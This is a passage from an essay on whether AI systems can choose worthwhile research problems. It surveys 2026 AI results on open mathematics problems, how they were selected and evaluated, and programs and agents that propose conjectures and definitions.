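Relativity was the exception. The model picked Einstein's explanation in all 12 trials even with the labels changed, because the expression (1 − v²)^(−1/2) is recognisable under any labels. A disguised test of general relativity would have the same problem, since its equations are at least as distinctive.

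Memory may not explain the whole drop from 87 to 48 per cent, though. The model was also right in 83 per cent of trials on two invented cases when these had meaningful names. It could not have remembered the answers to these cases, so the names must have helped in some other way, perhaps by indicating what kind of thing each quantity was. Removing the names can therefore make a problem harder to solve, as well as preventing the model from recalling the answer.

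### A test that leaves out the problem

Hla's prompts list observations that contradict the old physics, and the third step of the Einstein Test does much the same. In both cases, the system has to explain something that somebody else has already identified as important. Neither tests the kind of judgement Einstein made in 1907, when he treated a tiny violation of Galileo's rule as a serious flaw.

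To test for that judgement, researchers could train a model on physics up to the end of 1906, in several languages, and give it no list of anomalies. They would ask it which ten problems most deserve the next decade of work, and why, then compare its choices with what physicists of the time considered urgent. In a 1900 lecture, Lord Kelvin described two "clouds" over physics, the failure to detect the Earth's motion through the ether and the wrong predictions for how much heat gases absorb. Both turned out to be important, but a model that named them might only be repeating him. A model would be much more impressive if it worked out for itself that the obvious repairs to Newton's gravity break Galileo's rule, and argued that this mattered.

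Limiting the list to ten keeps a model from succeeding by objecting to everything. Suppose physicists in 1906 could have named 200 open problems, and 10 of them later transformed the field. A random list of ten would include, on average, half of one such problem (10 × 10 ÷ 200), and three or more less than 1 per cent of the time. The researchers would need to repeat this for many fields and dates, including some where an exciting anomaly came to nothing. In 1903, for example, the physicist René Blondlot announced a new kind of radiation called N-rays, and other scientists reported seeing it too, but it did not exist. A model with good judgement should sometimes advise people to carry on with ordinary work.

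Two comparisons would make the results easier to interpret. Levine and his colleagues have already built what they call a modern twin of Talkie, with the same design but trained on text from the web. If the twin can't explain why light should bend in an accelerating cabin, even though its training text covers relativity, Talkie's failure is probably due to its size. Researchers could also train a copy of Talkie with a page about relativity deliberately added, to find out how much a leak of later text matters. If a single page is enough to produce the "discovery", they would have to check Talkie's training text far more carefully before trusting a success.

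Wolf's version of the test uses a recent discovery that the model has not seen. Researchers could instead ask today's best models which current problems deserve attention, then wait to see what happens. This would avoid leaks and the shortage of old text, but it could take decades. The researchers would also have to keep the models' lists sealed during that time, or scientists might take up a problem because an AI had named it.

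## The open problems in mathematics that AI solved in 2026

Mathematicians have published lists of open problems for more than a century, so nobody needs to ask an AI which ones deserve attention. In 2026, AI systems solved many of the best-known problems on those lists. On 20 May, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had disproved a conjecture about distances between points that Paul Erdős had made in 1946. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* describes the conjecture as simple to explain and mathematically deep. Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which he presented in July. OpenAI released *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* in August and a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem in September. The Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the motion of fluids, is one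 of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, and solving it took 10,000 AI agents and millions of dollars of computing.

### The October release

On 6 October, OpenAI published 722 papers on 372 open problems, all from an unreleased model. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says the average result cost about as much as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, the company's most expensive consumer service. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) very roughly estimates this at $100 to $1,000. Almost every result came from a single agent given a single prompt, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026). OpenAI released the prompts for only ten results, each with a summary of the model's reasoning.

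TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems. The model therefore got a publishable result on about 9 per cent of them. OpenAI did not explain who compiled the problems or how. Henry Wilton, one of the mathematicians who responded in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), thought that serious scientific discussion of the model was impossible without that information.

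Leech and colleagues break the 372 down by type. Apart from the number of counterexamples, the counts below come from their percentages.

| Type of result | Problems | Share of the 372 |
|---|---|---|
| Full solution | about 234 | 63% |
| Solution of special cases | about 100 | 27% |
| Other progress | about 37 | 10% |
| Complete proof in Lean | about 156 | 42% |
| Counterexample | 78 | 21% |

The first three rows add up to the total, and the last two overlap with them. Lean is a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. Someone still has to confirm that the statement in Lean matches the original problem, which is easier for some problems than for others. By 10 October, OpenAI had withdrawn three of the proofs and repaired 14. Leech and colleagues regard repairs as normal in research mathematics.

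The success rate depends heavily on who chooses the problems. An earlier OpenAI announcement reported a success rate of 45 per cent. At the other extreme, *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) reported a best score of 3 per cent. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that lists Erdős's problems, picked 68 of the 652 still open in August for their interest and difficulty. Five AI systems then tried to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, with 300 dollars' worth of computing per problem and no human help. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, and the other four systems solved none. The systems and budgets also differed, so these rates can't measure progress, but they suggest that a success rate means little unless we know how the problems were chosen.

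### The hundred most-discussed problems

Fixing the list of problems first is a fairer way to judge the importance of the results. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had been resolved in the six months before December 2026. That is more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025 combined, and the previous record for a single year was four.

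The most famous of the 32 is the Riemann hypothesis, which Alpöge proved on 20 November with internal Claude models. Three days later, Anthropic released a proof that VP ≠ VNP. This means that, for large tables of numbers, a formula called the permanent takes vastly more additions and multiplications to compute than a closely related formula, the determinant. *167 Years, Then a Week* (Herbst, 2026) explains that computer scientists had treated this problem since the late 1970s as an algebraic warm-up for their most famous question, whether every problem whose answer is easy to check is also easy to solve.

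Ranking problems by mentions has the advantage that no AI company chose them. But the count cannot measure how well AI finds problems, because a question has to circulate for years before hundreds of papers mention it. If a model had posed an excellent new question in October, it could not have reached the top 100 by December.

### Whether models are mainly good at counterexamples

In August 2026, before most of these results, the Fields medallist Timothy Gowers asked whether models had a particular talent for counterexamples. A counterexample refutes a general claim by producing one case where it fails. Gowers (2026), in *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?*, noted that models could also prove difficult statements, but that almost all their most famous successes so far had been counterexamples. He gave four examples:

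- **Unit distances:** the model found sets of points with more pairs at the same distance than Erdős had thought possible.
- **The Jacobian conjecture:** the counterexample is a set of polynomial formulas in three variables that passes a simple test for being reversible but is not.
- **Sofic groups:** mathematicians had wanted to know whether finite permutations can approximate every group (an algebraic description of symmetry), and the model constructed a group that they cannot.
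- **Ramsey numbers:** the model showed that k colours can colour the links in a surprisingly large network without any triangle of a single colour.

The later figures don't support the idea that AI has a special talent for finding counterexamples. Counterexamples made up 21 per cent of the October results. djbinder found that, among the 300 most-discussed problems, counterexamples made up about a fifth of what AI had resolved, compared with a quarter of what people had resolved over the previous decade.

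Gowers's observation was probably not a coincidence, though. If one AI result in five is a counterexample, four chosen at random would all be counterexamples about once in 600 tries. He chose his four as illustrations, which exaggerates the contrast, but he also said that almost all the famous cases fitted the pattern. The models may have become better at long proofs between August and October. Counterexamples may also have come first because many are short and easy to check. Anyone with a computer algebra program can confirm the Jacobian counterexample in seconds.

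Gowers also pointed out that it's hard to say what a counterexample is. Ivan Vinogradov proved that there is a number N beyond which every odd number is a sum of three primes. This refutes the claim that every N has an exception somewhere beyond it. So by the obvious definition he found a counterexample, but nobody would describe his theorem that way. Gowers suggests looking at which object the mathematician was really struggling with. For Vinogradov, this was the large odd number that he had to split into three primes, rather than N.

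One of the October results in *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) is a proof that five colours are not enough to colour the plane if any two points exactly one unit apart must differ in colour. This is a theorem about every possible colouring, but it is equivalent to the existence of a finite set of points that can't be coloured this way with five colours, which sounds like a counterexample. Two careful people could classify the result differently, so the gap between a fifth and a quarter may not mean anything.

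Another of Gowers's arguments was soon out of date. He reasoned that if models were better than people at every part of mathematics, their speed would have led to far more results than anyone had seen. The October release came eight weeks later and removed this reason for thinking that models lagged at something. However, models could solve a large number of stated problems and still be weak at posing new ones.

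### Points one unit apart

Erdős asked how many pairs among n points on a flat sheet can be exactly one unit apart. A square grid with one unit between neighbours has about 2n such pairs. In a large grid, more pairs are exactly 5 units apart, because most points have 12 others at that distance, such as the point 3 steps across and 4 steps up. Shrinking the whole grid by a factor of five makes those distances one unit, which gives about 6n pairs.

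Erdős chose the distance to suit the size of the grid and got about

n^(1 + c/log log n)

pairs, where c is a constant. As n grows, the exponent slowly falls towards 1. He conjectured that no arrangement could do much better, and ChatAI's *OpenAI Claims AI Solved One of Math's Most Famous Problems* (2026) reports that researchers believed for decades that variations on the grid were the best possible. OpenAI's model found arrangements with at least n^(1 + δ) pairs for arbitrarily large n, where δ is a small positive number that stays the same as n grows.

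The grid has many pairs of points the same distance apart because of how certain numbers factor. The Gaussian integer a + bi, where i² = −1, represents the point a steps across and b steps up from the origin. In the Gaussian integers, the prime 5 factors as (2 + i)(2 − i). Squaring 2 + i gives 3 + 4i, which is one of the 12 grid points at distance 5 from the origin. The more prime factors of this kind a distance has, the more grid points lie at that distance.

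The model replaced the Gaussian integers with larger number systems, in which many more elements have the same length, and projected them onto the plane. To show that suitable systems exist, it used work on class field towers that Evgeny Golod and Igor Shafarevich published in 1964. The solution needed an unexpected link between a question about points in the plane and a specialised part of number theory, but no new concept, since mathematicians had had all the necessary ideas for sixty years.

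The model also disproved a conjecture that specialists believed, but this took much less independence than Copernicus needed to reject the accepted view that the Earth stands still. Anyone who works on a conjecture knows that it may be false and can look for a disproof, whereas nobody had posed the motion of the Earth to Copernicus as an open problem.

Other solutions also depended on links between areas of mathematics. The mathematician Roman Sauer's favourite trick is to replace a manifold, a kind of curved space, with an object from ergodic theory, the study of how moving systems behave in the long run. He told Proofs and Prompts that the trick and two papers on it appear in the model's solutions to two problems that "could not be farther apart". He called the solutions deeply creative, even though they used his own trick.

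### A strip without zeros

The most admired October result concerns the zeros of Riemann's zeta function, which are the complex numbers at which the function equals zero. The zeros that matter lie in a vertical strip where the real part is between 0 and 1, and their positions determine how evenly the prime numbers are spread. The Riemann hypothesis is that they all lie on the strip's centre line, where the real part is ½. Before October, mathematicians could rule out zeros only in a sliver along each edge of the strip, and these slivers get narrower higher up.

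OpenAI's model proved that no zeros have a real part above 7/8. Because the strip is symmetrical, none have a real part below 1/8 either, so the proof rules out a quarter of the strip's width. It follows that the number of primes below x differs from the predicted number by at most about x^(7/8). The Riemann hypothesis would imply a smaller limit of about x^(1/2). There are about 1.8 × 10²² primes below 10²⁴, and the two limits there are roughly 10²¹ and 10¹². Alex Kontorovich, a mathematician at Rutgers University, wrote that a person who had done this would have received an instant Fields Medal.

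The proof is 199 pages long. Leech and colleagues infer that it took far more than three hours of computing, because OpenAI did not use its standard procedure. The proof contains a new sieve, a method of counting numbers by removing those with unwanted factors. The paper describes its contribution as making two existing methods of comparison compatible. This looks much more like a long construction with known tools than the invention of a concept.

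Even so, the mathematician Frank Calegari wrote that nobody had imagined proving the result without also proving the Riemann hypothesis. Experts had thought of the weaker statement but apparently didn't think they could prove it separately. A model can succeed simply because it will spend days on a goal that experts have dismissed as out of reach.

Two solutions are too few to represent all 372. Scientific American, as quoted by Slashdot, expected mathematicians to need months to work out whether the proofs contain important new ideas or mostly combine existing techniques. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, already credits all the papers with clever new ideas, and thinks mathematicians will do all sorts of new things with those ideas once they understand them.

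### Finding problems inside a proof

Nobody gave the model a list of steps for its 199 pages. *Mathematics in the Dark Forest* (Anderson, 2026) describes ordinary research as hours of working through examples, guessing at lemmas (smaller results on the way to a larger one), finding out why the guesses are wrong, and "carving out the right definitions". Each lemma is a problem that somebody had to formulate. On this view, a system that can prove hard theorems is already good at finding problems, and people overlook this ability because they read only the paper's title.

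The solution to Hilbert's tenth problem over the rational numbers supports this view. The problem asks whether an algorithm can take any polynomial equation and decide whether it has a solution in fractions. Mathematicians have known since 1970 that no algorithm can do this for whole-number solutions. The natural plan for extending that result to fractions was to find a formula that picks out the whole numbers from among the fractions, using only the existence of solutions in fractions, but nobody could find one. With such a formula, an algorithm for fractions would also work for whole numbers, which is impossible.

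OpenAI's model proved that there is no algorithm for fractions either, by a route that Leech and colleagues say avoids defining the whole numbers. So the model did not take as given the obvious sub-problem of finding a formula that defines them. Specialists already had some reason to doubt that the formula exists, because a conjecture Barry Mazur proposed in 1992 implies that it doesn't. But the conjecture did not give them another route to a proof. The proof also relies on two other new number theory results in the October release. If the model itself worked out that it needed them, it found two research problems while solving a third.

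Choosing good definitions can be most of the work of proving a theorem. Bessis (2026), in *The fall of the theorem economy*, recalls that his second-best theorem was "shockingly easy to prove" and took only a few pages once he had the preliminaries right. Simon made the same point about structuring problems in general.

Choosing a lemma is still very different from choosing a field's next question. A lemma is good if it helps to prove the theorem, and the model can find out by trying. Pavlov had no such test when he decided to study his dogs' early salivation. Proofs therefore show that a model can formulate problems when a fixed goal determines their value, but they are much weaker evidence that it could judge a problem's value without such a goal.

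One way to judge how much the models invented is to see whether mathematicians reuse the lemmas. A lemma that only serves its own proof was probably a convenient step, but one that mathematicians adopt for other purposes was a discovery in itself. Four other papers in the October release cite the zeta function result, and it has already led to further work. Those are uses of the theorem, though, and nobody has yet counted how often mathematicians reuse the lemmas.

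### What a fixed statement supplies

The opposite reading is that the problem's statement contributes much to the solution. Anderson describes a new way of doing mathematics, in which someone finds an open problem that a respected mathematician cared enough to publish, gives a model the link with a few words of encouragement, and waits an hour or two. He calls a list of open problems "a bullseye painted on your field".

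*OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, from the newsletter thezvi, argues that the barrier is often just asking the right question. After OpenAI announced its August results, two other models, Sol and Fable, also proved in ordinary chat windows that non-sofic groups exist. They could apparently have done this earlier, but nobody had got them to. Unlike earlier users, people who tried after the announcement knew that a model could solve the problem. Kuhn made that kind of assurance part of his definition of a puzzle.

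People may also have misjudged which problems were hard. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, suggests in Scientific American's *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture* that a problem's reputation for difficulty keeps experts and students away, so the problem stays unsolved and its reputation grows. He expects models to keep finding easy solutions to supposedly hard problems. That would explain some of the October results, but probably not a 199-page proof about the zeta function.

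When attempts are cheap, judging a problem's difficulty beforehand is less necessary. A mathematician who picks the wrong problem can lose years, so a large part of the skill is choosing one that is both important and solvable. OpenAI could try all 4,000. If Leech and colleagues' estimate is right and failed attempts cost as much as successful ones, the whole set would have cost between $400,000 and $4 million, or about $1,000 to $11,000 per result, not counting the zeta function proof. Trying everything works only because a computer or a specialist can recognise a correct proof, and because the problems on the list were already worth solving. Wilton calls open problems a resource that mathematicians built up over decades or even centuries, and he thinks mathematicians gave them their value.

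This reading also has a weakness, because people had the same fixed statements as the models, and for much longer. Every mathematician since 1859 could read the Riemann hypothesis and would have recognised a valid proof, but that did not make it easy to prove. Clear statements and reliable checks explain why companies could train models on mathematics and try them on thousands of problems, but not how a model came to use class field towers.

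The two readings are more compatible than their supporters suggest. The models formulate many problems on the way to a goal, but so far people have supplied the goals. That arrangement may not last long, because the supply of famous problems is limited. If AI systems kept up the pace of the second half of 2026, they would solve the remaining 68 problems on djbinder's list in about 13 months, although those are probably harder. Mathematicians would then depend more on thinking about what the good conjectures should be, the part of their work that Nicholas Williams stressed to Proofs and Prompts.

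## Machines that propose conjectures and definitions

Mathematicians value good questions and definitions partly because these determine what there is to prove. For example, they once disagreed about whether 1 is a prime number. If 1 is prime, 6 has infinitely many prime factorisations (2 × 3, 1 × 2 × 3, 1 × 1 × 2 × 3 and so on). If it isn't, every whole number above 1 has exactly one prime factorisation. Neither definition is false, so a proof checker would accept either. Mathematicians exclude 1 because that makes the theorem about factorisation simpler to state and use.

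In *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) describe mathematical research as a cycle of asking new questions, developing frameworks for answering them, and proving results. They consider finding interesting conjectures and the right definitions at least as important as proving the conjectures. But their project tests only proofs. Mathematicians had already posed its ten problems in their own research, and about 30 experts graded the AI systems' answers. The organisers wrote in June 2026 that they had no concrete proposal for measuring whether AI can produce interesting conjectures or useful definitions. A February roundup from Anthropic (2026) had argued that evaluation would have to move in that direction.

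Mathematicians also disagree about what questions and theories are for. In *The Two Cultures of Mathematics* (2000), Timothy Gowers distinguished people who solve problems to understand mathematics better from people who want to understand mathematics to solve more problems. The first group tends to build theories. Gowers defended the second, which includes many people in his own field of combinatorics. He argued that their work has general ideas too, but that these are often rules of thumb rather than theorems, such as trying a random structure when you want a large one that avoids some pattern. The two groups could easily judge the same new definition differently, because the first would care more about whether it explains something and the second about whether it helps solve problems.

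### From AM to knots

Douglas Lenat wrote the first famous program for inventing mathematics, AM, for his Stanford doctorate in 1976. It started with about 115 simple concepts, such as sets, and about 250 rules of thumb for creating new concepts and rating how interesting they were. One rule was to look at extreme cases. Once AM had multiplication and divisors, this rule led it to numbers with very few divisors, including the primes, which have exactly two. AM could not prove anything, but it later conjectured that prime factorisations are unique and that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, as Christian Goldbach had suggested in 1742.

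Critics asked how much of this Lenat had supplied. In 1984 Graeme Ritchie and Keith Hanna argued that his published account did not match the program, and that some crucial steps seemed to depend on rules designed for the purpose. Lenat and John Seely Brown explained AM's success differently that year. AM stored its concepts as short programs in Lisp, a language whose basic operations suit elementary mathematics, so a small change to one program often produced another meaningful concept. On either account, much of AM's success came from choices Lenat made before the first run. He could also tell AM during a run which concepts interested him. As AM moved away from its starting concepts, the new ones it produced became duller.

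In the 1980s, Siemion Fajtlowicz, a mathematician at the University of Houston, gave his program Graffiti the narrower task of proposing inequalities about graphs, which are sets of points with lines between some of them. Graffiti came to keep an inequality only if it was true of every graph in the program's memory and gave a tighter bound for at least one of those graphs than any inequality the program already had.

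A small example needs three measurements of a graph:

- **Independence number:** the size of the largest set of points with no line between any two of them.
- **Radius:** the distance from the most central point to the point farthest from it, counted in lines.
- **Average distance:** the mean distance over all pairs of points.

Suppose the program is looking for lower bounds on the independence number, and its memory holds only the first three graphs in this table.

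| Graph | Independence number | Radius | Average distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triangle | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Path with 4 points | 2 | 2 | 1.67 |
| Cycle with 5 points | 2 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Star with 4 points | 3 | 1 | 1.5 |

The radius never exceeds the independence number in the first three graphs, so the program keeps that inequality. The average distance never exceeds the independence number either, but this bound is no better than the radius for the triangle and worse for the path and the cycle, so the program discards it even though it is true.

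The next graph to add is the star, which has one point in the middle and a line from it to each of the other three. The radius shows only that the star's independence number is at least 1, while the average distance shows that it is at least 1.5. The program therefore now keeps the average-distance inequality, which it had thrown away. Mathematicians found this inequality interesting too. The real Graffiti proposed it, and Fan Chung proved it for all connected graphs in 1988.

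The star also rules out a false conjecture. In the first three graphs, the radius equals the independence number, so without the star the program would also have proposed that the independence number never exceeds the radius. In the star, the independence number is 3 and the radius is 1.

Graffiti's rule for what counts as interesting depends on the graphs it has stored. People chose the first graphs, the measurements and the form of the statements, much as they chose BACON's columns. The rule is still useful because it removes a huge number of true statements that add nothing to what the program already holds.

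The Ramanujan Machine, which researchers at the Technion in Israel described in *Nature* in 2021, looks for formulas for famous constants. It computes many continued fractions (fractions nested inside fractions) to high precision and looks for matches with simple expressions in numbers such as e and π. One of its formulas is

e = 3 − 1/(4 − 2/(5 − 3/(6 − …))).

If you stop at the 6, this gives 2.71875, and e is about 2.71828. Agreement to many digits makes a coincidence unlikely but doesn't prove the formula. Frank Calegari complained that the early formulas followed easily from classical results. The search can test whether a formula is probably true, but not whether it would surprise an expert.

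Also in 2021, DeepMind researchers worked with the Oxford mathematicians Marc Lackenby and András Juhász on knots, which mathematicians treat as closed loops of string. Some measurements of a knot come from algebra and others from the geometry of the space around it, and the mathematicians suspected that the two kinds were connected. The team trained a neural network to predict an algebraic measurement, the signature, from about a dozen geometric ones. The network was right about 78 per cent of the time. The team then checked which inputs affected its predictions most, and three stood out.

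Lackenby and Juhász combined those three numbers into a new quantity, which they named the natural slope. They conjectured that it is close to twice the signature, with the difference limited by the knot's volume. They found counterexamples to their first version of the conjecture and proved a corrected one. The network had narrowed the search, but the mathematicians chose the problem, defined the new quantity and corrected the conjecture.

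### Conjectures with part of a proof attached

Language models can write a conjecture about almost anything, so the main difficulty is now choosing among conjectures rather than producing them. *MECA* (Long, Zhang et al., 2026) describes a system that develops each conjecture together with a partial argument for or against it, called a mechanism. The system records what each mechanism requires, what it establishes and what is missing.

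Their example compares two versions of an optimisation method, each of which takes a step from the same starting point. The versions measure distance slightly differently. If the curvature of the first measure is at least μ, and the two curvatures differ by at most ε, a short argument shows that

distance between the two new points ≤ (ε/μ) × length of the second version's step.

With ε/μ = 0.01, the methods end up at most 1 per cent of a step apart. But the argument assumes that both new points lie in the region where the curvature conditions hold. Nobody has shown this yet, so MECA records it as a gap. Another mechanism might fill it, for instance by showing that a small enough step always stays inside the region.

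Some of MECA's AI agents propose mechanisms and revise the conjecture to fit them, while others check the mathematics and judge whether the question is worth asking. The system rejects direct corollaries and superficial changes to known results. It accepts a conjecture only when the mechanisms establish a substantial part of the route and leave one to three precise gaps. A final agent, which doesn't see the mechanisms, then tries to settle the conjecture or show that it is trivial.

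This is a sensible way to find tractable problems, and it suits what Kuhn called puzzles, because a partial argument gives the solver some reason to expect a solution. But it would exclude an important question that nobody knew how to begin answering.

Long and colleagues tested whether MECA could reconstruct the main results of 20 papers published after 2023. For each paper, they gave it anonymised summaries of seven earlier papers. An evaluator picked the closest of up to three conjectures and scored its resemblance to the published result out of 100. MECA averaged 69, and a simpler system that drafted and revised its conjectures averaged 48. MECA did best at recovering the general setting (18 points out of 20) and worst at working out where the result stops being true (6 out of 15).

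The researchers chose the seven summaries knowing which result they wanted the system to recover, so they had already done much of the problem-finding. The underlying language model may also have been trained on some of the target papers, as can happen in the historical tests of relativity. The comparison with the simpler system is more informative than the score of 69, because both systems received the same summaries.

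In a second experiment, the researchers gave 100 of MECA's conjectures to an automated prover for up to five hours each. It proved 35, refuted 11 and left 54 unresolved. The researchers attributed 44 of the unresolved cases to technical difficulty and 10 to faults such as missing assumptions or ambiguous wording. They count refutations as successes because a precise conjecture can be useful even if it is false.

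These figures show that most of the conjectures were clear enough to work on. They don't show how many were interesting, because a prover can settle a trivial question or fail to settle a tedious one. Neither experiment measured what share of the conjectures mathematicians would want to work on.

### Searching for the next Riemann hypothesis

In *LLM Framework for Discovering Major Mathematical Conjectures*, Wong, Zeng and colleagues (2025) had a more ambitious goal, which was to find conjectures whose proofs could reorganise a whole field. They told GPT Pro, an OpenAI model, to generate 20 candidates without imitating famous conjectures. They then prompted it to act as a critic and score each candidate out of ten for foundationality (whether it concerns something basic), novelty and potential significance. Two candidates scored at least 8 on all three. The highest scorer, with 8.5 on each,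 was the "Boundary Extendability Spectral Unification Conjecture".

Wong and colleagues also translated the 20 candidates into Lean. Lean accepted every statement as grammatical, and neither its search for an existing theorem nor a standard automatic proof method settled any of them. The researchers take this as a sign that the candidates are neither already known nor trivial.

The Lean checks are much weaker than they sound. The statements printed in the paper have roughly the form "if an object belongs to class A and has features B and C, then it has relation D," where the letters stand for labels that the statements don't define mathematically. Lean can't prove such a statement from the labels alone, and it would also fail to prove a meaningless sentence of the same form.

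Two entries in the list, titled "Multi Direction Candidate Screening Draft" and "Three Direction Conjecture List", passed all the Lean checks, though neither appears to be a single conjecture. GPT Pro gave both 2 out of 10 on every scale, so in these cases it was a better filter than the formal test. But GPT Pro had also written the candidates, and we can't infer from its scores for the best ones whether a mathematician would agree. The experiment therefore doesn't measure what share of the candidates experts would find worthwhile.

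### How theorems build on one another

Mathematicians often find a question by changing an existing theorem, for example by weakening one of its assumptions or moving it to a new setting. Kambhamettu, Krashen and Ungar (2026), in *Guiding AI Agents to Generate Conjectures*, have AI agents record such changes before making their own conjectures. An agent starts from one paper and follows citations backwards and forwards. It builds a graph in which each point is a theorem and each arrow describes what changed between an earlier theorem and a later one, including the new idea that made the change possible.

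One example concerns Wythoff Nim, a game with two piles of tokens. A player removes any number of tokens from one pile, or the same number from both, and whoever takes the last token wins. The player about to move will lose against good play if the piles hold 1 and 2 tokens, 3 and 5, or 4 and 7, and the golden ratio gives a formula for the whole sequence of these losing positions. The starting paper proved that if someone relabels finitely many positions as wins or losses, the other losing positions eventually follow the old pattern, shifted by a whole number.

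Kambhamettu and colleagues gave this paper to two agents. One built a graph of theorems, and the other was free to use any method. Both tried to extend the result to a family of related games and found that a whole-number shift did not work. The unconstrained agent took this to mean that the theorem applied only to the original game, tested 406 rectangular patterns of relabelling there, and proposed a refinement. The graph-building agent recorded the failure and kept reading. It found a theorem, two citation steps away, that gives fractional shifts for some of the related games. It then conjectured a formula for the shifts that covers every finite relabelling of every game in the family.

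The second agent treated a failed guess as something to explain, which is closer to how scientists in Kuhn's account use anomalies. Its conjecture still extends two existing theorems. The method favours such extensions, and the researchers acknowledge that it may miss unexpected phenomena and links between distant areas.

They repeated the comparison for 30 papers, with one conjecture from each kind of agent per paper. Both kinds used Claude Opus 5.5 and had up to an hour and seven dollars. Three other language models then judged which conjecture would contribute more to its field. Each judge saw each pair in both orders, and a choice counted only if the judge made it both times. Of the 90 verdicts, 50 favoured the agent with the graph, 29 the unconstrained agent, and 11 were ties. The table leaves out ties.

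| Quality | Share of verdicts favouring the graph |
|---|---|
| Overall | 63% |
| Significance | 66% |
| Ambition | 64% |
| Insight | 63% |
| Novelty | 58% |
| Clarity | 46% |
| Plausibility | 32% |

The overall advantage is less certain than it would be with 90 independent verdicts, because three judges often agree about the same pair. When the researchers treated each paper as one observation, the 95 per cent interval ran from 47 to 79 per cent, which includes the 50 per cent that would mean no advantage.

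A mathematician also compared the conjectures for 12 of the papers, all his or her own, without knowing which agent had produced each conjecture. The mathematician preferred the graph-based conjecture in 8 cases. This is weak evidence, because coin tosses would favor it in at least 8 of 12 cases about one time in five. Even this result doesn't show what share of the conjectures an expert found worthwhile, because the mathematician was only choosing between two options. The 8 preferred conjectures might all deserve years of work, or they might only have been better than poor alternatives.

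Further experiments suggest that recording the changes matters more than finding the right papers. When both agents built graphs, the method used to choose papers made no clear difference to the judges' preferences. When both agents had the same papers, the judges preferred a new agent that built a graph to one that didn't by 25 verdicts to 18, with 13 ties. This difference could also be chance, but it is in the same direction as the main result.

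The trade-off between ambition and plausibility is probably the most useful finding. A system trained on the judges' scores for ambition could start proposing grand but false claims, while one trained only on whether a prover succeeded could start proposing routine consequences of known theorems. Kambhamettu and colleagues suggest combining several signals, but nobody knows how much weight each should have.

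### Why a good definition is hard to reward

Requiring statements to be true rules out very little. *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics* (Barkeshli, Douglas and Freedman, 2026) illustrates this with a deliberately silly program that joins every pair of statements with "and". If it starts with 10 true statements, it has about 100 after one round, 10,000 after two and 10¹⁶ after four. They are all true, but nobody would want to read them.

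They propose ten criteria for a machine that discovers mathematics by itself. It should propose new definitions as well as theorems, pick out a few of its proposals as discoveries, and give reasons for the choice. One reason might be compression, meaning how much a new theorem or definition shortens the rest of mathematics. The machine should also be able to produce a research programme.

For example, suppose a library of proofs uses the 11-word phrase "whole number above 1 whose only divisors are 1 and itself" 1,000 times. Replacing it with "prime" saves 10 words each time, or 10,000 in total. The definition adds about 12 words, so the library becomes 9,988 words shorter. If the phrase appears only once, the definition makes the library two words longer.

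Compression is attractive as a measure because a computer can calculate it, but the result depends on the library, just as the result of Graffiti's rule depends on the stored graphs. Riemann's work on curvature would have shortened almost nothing in the physics of 1900, because physicists had not yet found a use for it. A definition can also score well on compression when it is merely convenient. For example, a name for "finite set with at least two elements" might save thousands of words without adding to anyone's understanding.

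It is hard to judge the importance of a mathematical definition when it is first proposed. In the late 1990s, Simon Colton's program HR defined a class of numbers whose count of divisors is itself one of their divisors. For example, 12 has six divisors, and 6 is one of them. Colton named these numbers refactorable, and later learned that two mathematicians had defined them in 1990. The definition is about as short and natural as that of a prime, a number with exactly two divisors, so someone who saw only the two definitions would have little reason to prefer either. Primes matter far more because of what people later proved about them, starting with unique factorisation.

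A proof checker can verify a proof within minutes, but mathematicians may take decades to find out whether a definition is useful. In *Mathematics in the Age of AI*, Tao (2026) describes how results become part of a field's standard theory as people restate them in their natural generality, find better proofs and connect them to other work. He considers this the slowest and most valuable stage of solving a problem, and the one AI can speed up least.

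Developers could train a model to predict that eventual verdict from the history of mathematics. The danger is what Tao calls Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good one once people aim at it. He lists several goals of mathematics, including solving problems, building theories, understanding the world and training young mathematicians. In the past, progress on one usually brought progress on the others, so mathematicians could reward solved problems and get new theories as well. A machine built for only one of these goals can advance it without advancing the others. A model trained to predict citations, for example, might learn which topics are fashionable.

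Barkeshli and colleagues do not rely on compression alone either. One of their criteria is that independent tests, including human evaluation, should support the machine's choice of discoveries. But human evaluators may disagree about what a definition is for, as Gowers's two cultures show.

Mathematicians don't reward this work very consistently either. Bessis thinks his best theorem is one he never wrote up. He announced it in a remark on the last slide of a talk, hoping that a younger mathematician would make it part of a broader theory. He later thought that by claiming the result he had removed the incentive for anyone else to build that theory. Most of the credit was for the theorem, so whoever developed the theory around it would get little.

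Guo (2026), in *Evaluating mathematical merit*, proposes that a paper judged as a human contribution should get no credit for anything standard AI tools could reproduce, even if a person did it by hand. Credit might remain for choosing the problem, making a decisive observation or creating a concept. This would encourage people to do the work that AI does badly, but it doesn't provide a way to judge which concepts are good. It would also stop rewarding people for inventing concepts if AI could do that too.

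### Reports of "research taste"

According to reports in October 2026, AI companies wanted to show that their models had research taste in mathematics, meaning that they could pick good problems, but the evidence for these reports is thin. On 23 October theHigherGeometer (2026), a Mastodon account, quoted an essay according to which OpenAI was going to say that its internal model Bel could start from one problem in a mathematician's area and find and exhaust all the related problems in that person's research programme. This is a second-hand prediction of what a company would claim. OpenAI's release of 6 October was about results on existing open problems, so it doesn't confirm the report.

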